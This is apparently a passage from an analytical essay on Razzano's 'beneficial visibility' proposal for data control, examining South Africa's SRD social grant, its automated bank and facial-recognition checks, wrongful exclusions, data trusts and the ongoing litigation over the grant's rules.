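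African policy attention has shifted further towards data and AI since 2021, according to a Carnegie brief covered in Biometric Update's *Digital infrastructure development dominates Africa's policy priorities* in April 2026. The brief estimates that only 36% of Africans use the internet, although about 80% live within reach of a broadband connection. Many of the people these policies affect will therefore have little experience of digital services, which was why Razzano worried about consent in 2020.

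Yilma and Wodajo describe research by Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska on Worldcoin, a company that built a biometric identification system in Kenya. The researchers found that the company had breached Kenya's 2019 Data Protection Act in several ways, so its conduct could be called unlawful without an AI law. Enforcing the Act was harder, particularly getting data deleted.

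## Social grants, AI and control over personal data

Since 2021 Razzano has been looking for something better than consent for people who are in no position to refuse a request for their data. She proposes "beneficial visibility", which means that people and communities control how visible they are in data, so that being visible benefits them. She introduced the idea in a report on precarious work and developed it in a paper on social grants. Between the two she wrote a paper on what governments can learn about AI from South Africa's existing digital systems.

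The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) has administered social grants since 2006, when the state paid about 12 million of them. By 2025 the number was 26.6 million, including about 8 million Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grants, now worth R370 a month (Damons, 2026, *Here's How Many People Receive a Sassa Grant*). The government introduced the SRD grant in 2020 as six months of Covid relief for people without an income. It is still paid, after a break in payments and a major fraud problem (Damons, 2026, *20 Years of Sassa*).

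### Four workers

The Atlantic fellowship programme's Covid fund paid for the first work, Razzano's *Working in the Shadows When the Light Is Nothing but a Torch* (2023). It is based on 2021 interviews with a sex worker, a former taxi driver, an e-hailing driver and a domestic worker. (Razzano's later paper dates the interviews to 2023, but that is the year the report came out.) The interviews covered how each person started the work, how the business runs, how lockdown affected it and what they wanted changed. Razzano then compared their accounts with research on law, politics and the economy.

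She argues mainly that South African politics treats a waged job as the normal way to earn a living, although informal and insecure work dominates. Wage earnings in the poorest households have not risen in real terms since apartheid. She therefore wants labour law and social protection to start from the fact that work is precarious, and she thinks workers themselves can say a good deal about what would help. The report has recommendations for workers, policymakers, lawmakers, labour institutions and employers, but she puts most weight on changing how the public talks about informal work. Success at that would be harder to judge than with the whistleblower law, where anyone can compare what ODAC asked for with what Parliament passed.

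Four interviews can show how a harm comes about but not how common it is. Razzano chose these four for variety and does not present them as representative.

The idea of beneficial visibility first appears in this report, as part of a framework for reform centred on workers. It came out of these interviews, and the law helps explain why. Sex work is a crime in South Africa, so people who register as sex workers admit to an offence, but they will probably miss out on relief if they stay hidden from the government. Undocumented migrants face a similar choice.

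### Lessons from systems already in use

The second work, Razzano's *AI and Exclusion in Public Digital Systems* (2024), came out through the African Observatory on Responsible AI. She argues that the utopian and dystopian predictions that followed ChatGPT overlook harms that AI can worsen now because of existing social and economic conditions. She adds that speculation about the future distracts governments from what African countries have learned by introducing digital systems. She draws her lessons from two South African public projects that involve payments, where the state and private companies have different aims. One of the projects probably concerns social grants, since she cites this paper in her later work on grants.

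The SRD grant is good evidence for her view. Every month SASSA runs automated checks on applicants' bank accounts and refuses anyone who received more than R624. According to *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025), the checks cannot distinguish wages from a loan, or from maintenance a mother receives for her children. Comparing deposits with a fixed threshold can therefore wrongly exclude people, even without advanced AI.

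But older systems show only some of the risks of using AI to decide who gets a grant. Lawyers could challenge the R624 test because it is a written rule that they could read. If SASSA used a model that had learned its criteria from past decisions, the model might make similar mistakes without anyone being able to identify the rule responsible. In *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant*, Gaffley (2026) thinks the SRD grant's problems could recur wherever AI systems make this kind of decision. He does not consider automated decisions unlawful in themselves, but wants governments to monitor whether they comply with the constitution.

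### Biometric registration

IT for Change, an Indian organisation that works on digital policy, commissioned the third work, Razzano's *Beneficial Visibility*. It is undated, but its newest sources are from late 2024 and it does not mention an important January 2025 court ruling on the SRD grant, so she probably finished writing around that time.

The paper is about datafication, the turning of people's lives and dealings into data that institutions act on. This has a long history in South Africa's grant system. In 1996 a government commission recommended centralising the grants and paying private companies to distribute them, but it was sceptical of biometrics. STIAS's *Weaving welfare technopolitics into the futures of data* says that in 2012 SASSA hired one such company, Cash Paymaster Services, to design a national system that relied heavily on biometrics. Over about 18 months, 18.9 million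 people, most of them poor, queued to give photographs, fingerprints and voice recordings. SASSA later added facial recognition in a pilot for the SRD grant. Razzano notes that facial recognition was especially hard for people who had only the older paper identity book, which is still legally valid.

She treats grants as a women's issue, citing a government figure that 97% of people receiving the traditional grants (all except the SRD grant) were women. That is almost certainly too high. SASSA (2026) counts 19.2 million traditional grants, about 5.2 million of them for old age or disability. If 97% went to women, men could hold at most 11% of the old-age and disability grants, even if women collected every other grant. The 97% may instead describe the adults who collect child support grants. *Social assistance during South Africa's national lockdown* (2023) puts women at nearly 85% of grant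 recipients early in the pandemic. In a survey for Ipsos' *4 in 10 South Africans depend on government grants*, 49% of women and 31% of men received a grant. Women are clearly the majority of recipients, so the lower figures still support Razzano's point.

Two in three early recipients of the SRD grant were men, although women made up two-thirds of those who lost work between February and April 2020. Razzano blames a rule that barred people who already received another grant, including mothers who received the child support grant. *Social assistance during South Africa's national lockdown* supports her explanation, finding that men who applied were no more likely than women to succeed once other factors were taken into account. The government later let child support grant recipients apply, and by February 2023 SASSA was reporting that most applicants were women, according to SowetanLIVE's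 *Conditions for young people applying for R350 grant have not changed* (2023).

### Privacy as more than being let alone

Razzano thinks the usual legal idea of privacy does little for these women. The American lawyers Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis described privacy in the nineteenth century as a "right to be let alone", an idea rooted in private property and physical space. South Africa's Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in *Bernstein v Bester* (1996), where Judge Ackermann held that privacy lies on a continuum. The law protects a small, intimate core of personal life absolutely, but once people enter relationships outside that core, their activities acquire "a social dimension" and the state may limit their privacy.

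Razzano has two objections. Feminist critics have long pointed out that the home, on which this private sphere is modelled, is often where women have least freedom, and that privacy has shielded men who abuse them there. The idea is also individualistic, the same fault she had found in consent. Grant recipients have a further problem, because applying to the state takes them outside the protected core. The state must still justify any limit on their privacy, but they start from a weaker position.

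Razzano would base privacy on dignity, a connection South African common law already makes. In *NM v Smith* (2007), for example, the Constitutional Court dealt with the public disclosure of several women's HIV status. She also returns to ubuntu through the work of Sabelo Mhlambi. He argues that a model which uses data about many people to draw conclusions about a new person denies that person's individuality.

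She cites the grant registration system as a case where one person's loss of privacy exposes others, but does not explain how this happens. Howson and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the bank checks are likely to count money twice when it moves between members of a household. If a woman sends her brother R700 for groceries, he may lose his grant that month, even though the household has no more money than before.

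Razzano does not conclude that women should stay out of government databases. She draws on Shilpa Phadke, Shilpa Ranade and Sameera Khan, who write about Indian cities and argue that keeping women out of public space is worse than the risks they run there. She also cites Michael de Jongh's research, which found that shack-dwellers in South African cities got most of the state's help with poverty because they were easier to see than rural people, many of whom were poorer.

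### The four conditions

Beneficial visibility is meant to lie between full exposure and full concealment. People would be visible only as far as they need to be to get a benefit, and the benefit would have to arrive. Razzano connects this with data justice, or fairness in how people are made visible, represented and treated through data about them. She wants any mechanism for controlling data to:

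- serve both individual and collective interests;
- let people give permission and withdraw it;
- give them enough clear information to take part, including about the benefits and whether they materialise;
- ideally, give them a say in the system's results as well as in whether they take part.

Suppose SASSA suspects fraud and marks an SRD applicant's case as "referred". Howson and colleagues explain that she will usually have to verify her identity by facial recognition. SASSA texts a link to the number on her application, and she needs a phone with internet access and a good camera. If she applied on a neighbour's phone, she may be unable to complete the verification.

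To meet the condition on information, SASSA would have to tell her why it had flagged her, what it would compare her face with, how long it would keep the image and when her payments would resume. Permission is more difficult because she might agree to a single comparison but not to SASSA storing the image, and she might change her mind later. Her right to refuse is useful only if she can still get the grant by proving her identity another way, such as by taking her identity book to an office.

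Other recipients also have an interest in the check, because it can stop thieves from claiming grants in their names. But the software might fail more often for people with old identity photographs or cheap phones, and no single applicant could discover that, so SASSA would need to publish failure rates for different groups. To meet the last condition, recipients' representatives would help decide what happens after a failed check, for example whether payment stops at once or continues until an official has met the person. Meeting people in person would take time and money. *Beyond Digital Displacement* (2025), a working paper from the Institute of Development Studies, describes a similar tension across South Africa's digital grant system between the constitutional right to social security and reforms meant to improve efficiency.

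The government could make most of these changes by ordinary regulation. The four conditions are still a useful checklist because they require more than POPIA does. Razzano points out that POPIA's limits on collecting data impose a duty on the organisation but don't put the person's interests first.

SASSA's application form for the SRD grant collected more information than the agency needed. It asked people where they would find money if they did not get the grant. Howson and colleagues report that in June 2022 SASSA gave "self-exclusionary response found" as the reason for a quarter of its rejections, which presumably means that applicants' own answers had counted against them. SASSA no longer appears to give that reason.

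### Data trusts

Razzano suggests data trusts as one way to put beneficial visibility into practice. In a data trust, trustees manage data or data rights for a group of people. They could check that SASSA complied with the law and negotiate on recipients' behalf, for instance over limits on licensing intellectual property. She also suggests data stewardship, in which whoever looks after the data has a legal duty to act in the interests of the people it describes.

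Trustees would give the group someone to act for it, which her earlier note on collective rights did not, though it is still unclear how millions of recipients would choose them. A bigger problem is that the trustees would have little bargaining power. One applicant cannot refuse to give her data because she needs the money, and 8 million applicants need it just as much, so their trustees could not credibly threaten to withhold the data. They would have real power only if the law required SASSA to deal with them.

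Razzano gives no example of a data trust that has worked for South African grant recipients, so her proposal is untested for that group. She calls trusts "promising" and accepts that no single mechanism may meet all four conditions.

### People wrongly refused the SRD grant

Howson and colleagues provide figures on exclusion from the SRD grant, which Razzano's interviews could not. They surveyed 900 people living below the poverty line who had gone without the grant for at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024, and interviewed 58 people in depth. In an average month, 76% of those surveyed met the official criteria and should have received the grant.

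The survey is better evidence of how people lose the grant than of how many people lose it. It does not show that 76% of SASSA's refusals were wrong, because the researchers deliberately looked for poor people who had missed out. They found some of them online with help from Black Sash and #PayTheGrants, which campaign on grants. The researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which was suing the government over the same grant.

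Applicants can fail at any stage. The application is only online and only in English, the main language of fewer than 9% of households. The bank check may then wrongly count a gift or loan as income. People can appeal, but they may not submit new evidence, so an appeal mostly repeats the check they have already failed. About 98% of the 10 million appeals in the 2023/24 financial year were unsuccessful, which the department presented as a sign that its checks were working. Even approval did not guarantee payment. In May 2023 SASSA admitted that its option of sending cash by phone was not working, while 350,000 people were still waiting for money through it.

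In a documentary that Razzano quotes, a recipient whose payments were intermittent said she could not tell whether the problem was on her side or SASSA's. The survey suggests that such confusion is widespread, which supports Razzano's demand for better information. The survey also complicates her emphasis on visibility, because SASSA can see the money going into these people's accounts every month but misreads it and gives them no useful way to correct the mistake.

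Several estimates put the number of eligible people at between 16 and 17 million in 2022, but during the survey period the Treasury had budgeted for 8.5 million. Paying another 8 million people R370 a month would cost about R36 billion a year. Howson and colleagues argue that the budget makes large-scale exclusion inevitable, although SASSA says it rejects people only because they do not qualify. If Howson and colleagues are right, neither a fairer appeal nor a data trust could end this exclusion without more funding.

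### The court case

The Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants won their case in the High Court in Pretoria in January 2025. Judge Leonard Twala found several of the grant's regulations unconstitutional. He saw no reasonable justification for making vulnerable people apply only online, and ruled that once-off payments and gifts should not count as income. He ordered the government to accept applications in person and to raise the grant and the income threshold progressively. According to Gaffley, the invalid rules included those that authorised the automated bank and database checks.

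The ruling would give applicants some of what Razzano wants, including a way to apply without a phone. Two organisations won the ruling using existing constitutional rights, without needing a data trust or a new legal right to collective privacy.

The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026) reported in *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* that the Treasury put the cost of a larger grant and a higher threshold at R93 billion to R139 billion a year. Its lawyer argued that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide how to spend money. Counsel for SASSA and its parent department said that about 15 million people were on the system, and that having officials process their applications would cause "administrative paralysis". He said that people wrongly excluded because of outdated databases could appeal, but this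 is a weak answer given how often appeals fail.

Lawyers for the two organisations replied that their clients wanted gradual increases and that the Treasury had given only the maximum cost. They said the R20 increase in 2024 cost about R2 billion, less than 1% of the social assistance budget. According to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026), they also told the court that the databases had a 33% error rate. That figure may come from the grant's first version, when SASSA rejected about a third of applications, nearly all of them wrongly by one estimate. If so, it predates the monthly bank checks.

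The judges seemed most troubled by the online-only rule. Judge Pieter Meyer asked why SASSA offices could not help people too poor to buy a cellphone, and Judge Wendy Hughes asked what had changed since lockdown, when the government introduced online applications. The government pointed to self-help kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. The court could order in-person applications without ordering a larger grant, so the Treasury's estimate does not settle this part of the case.

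Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had not given judgment by 25 November 2026. The government has extended the SRD grant to March 2028, but at the Treasury's insistence it is waiting for the ruling before it moves ahead with the permanent income support policy meant to replace the grant. The social development department hopes to take that policy to Cabinet for final approval by the end of March 2027, and says it will have to revise the policy if the government loses.
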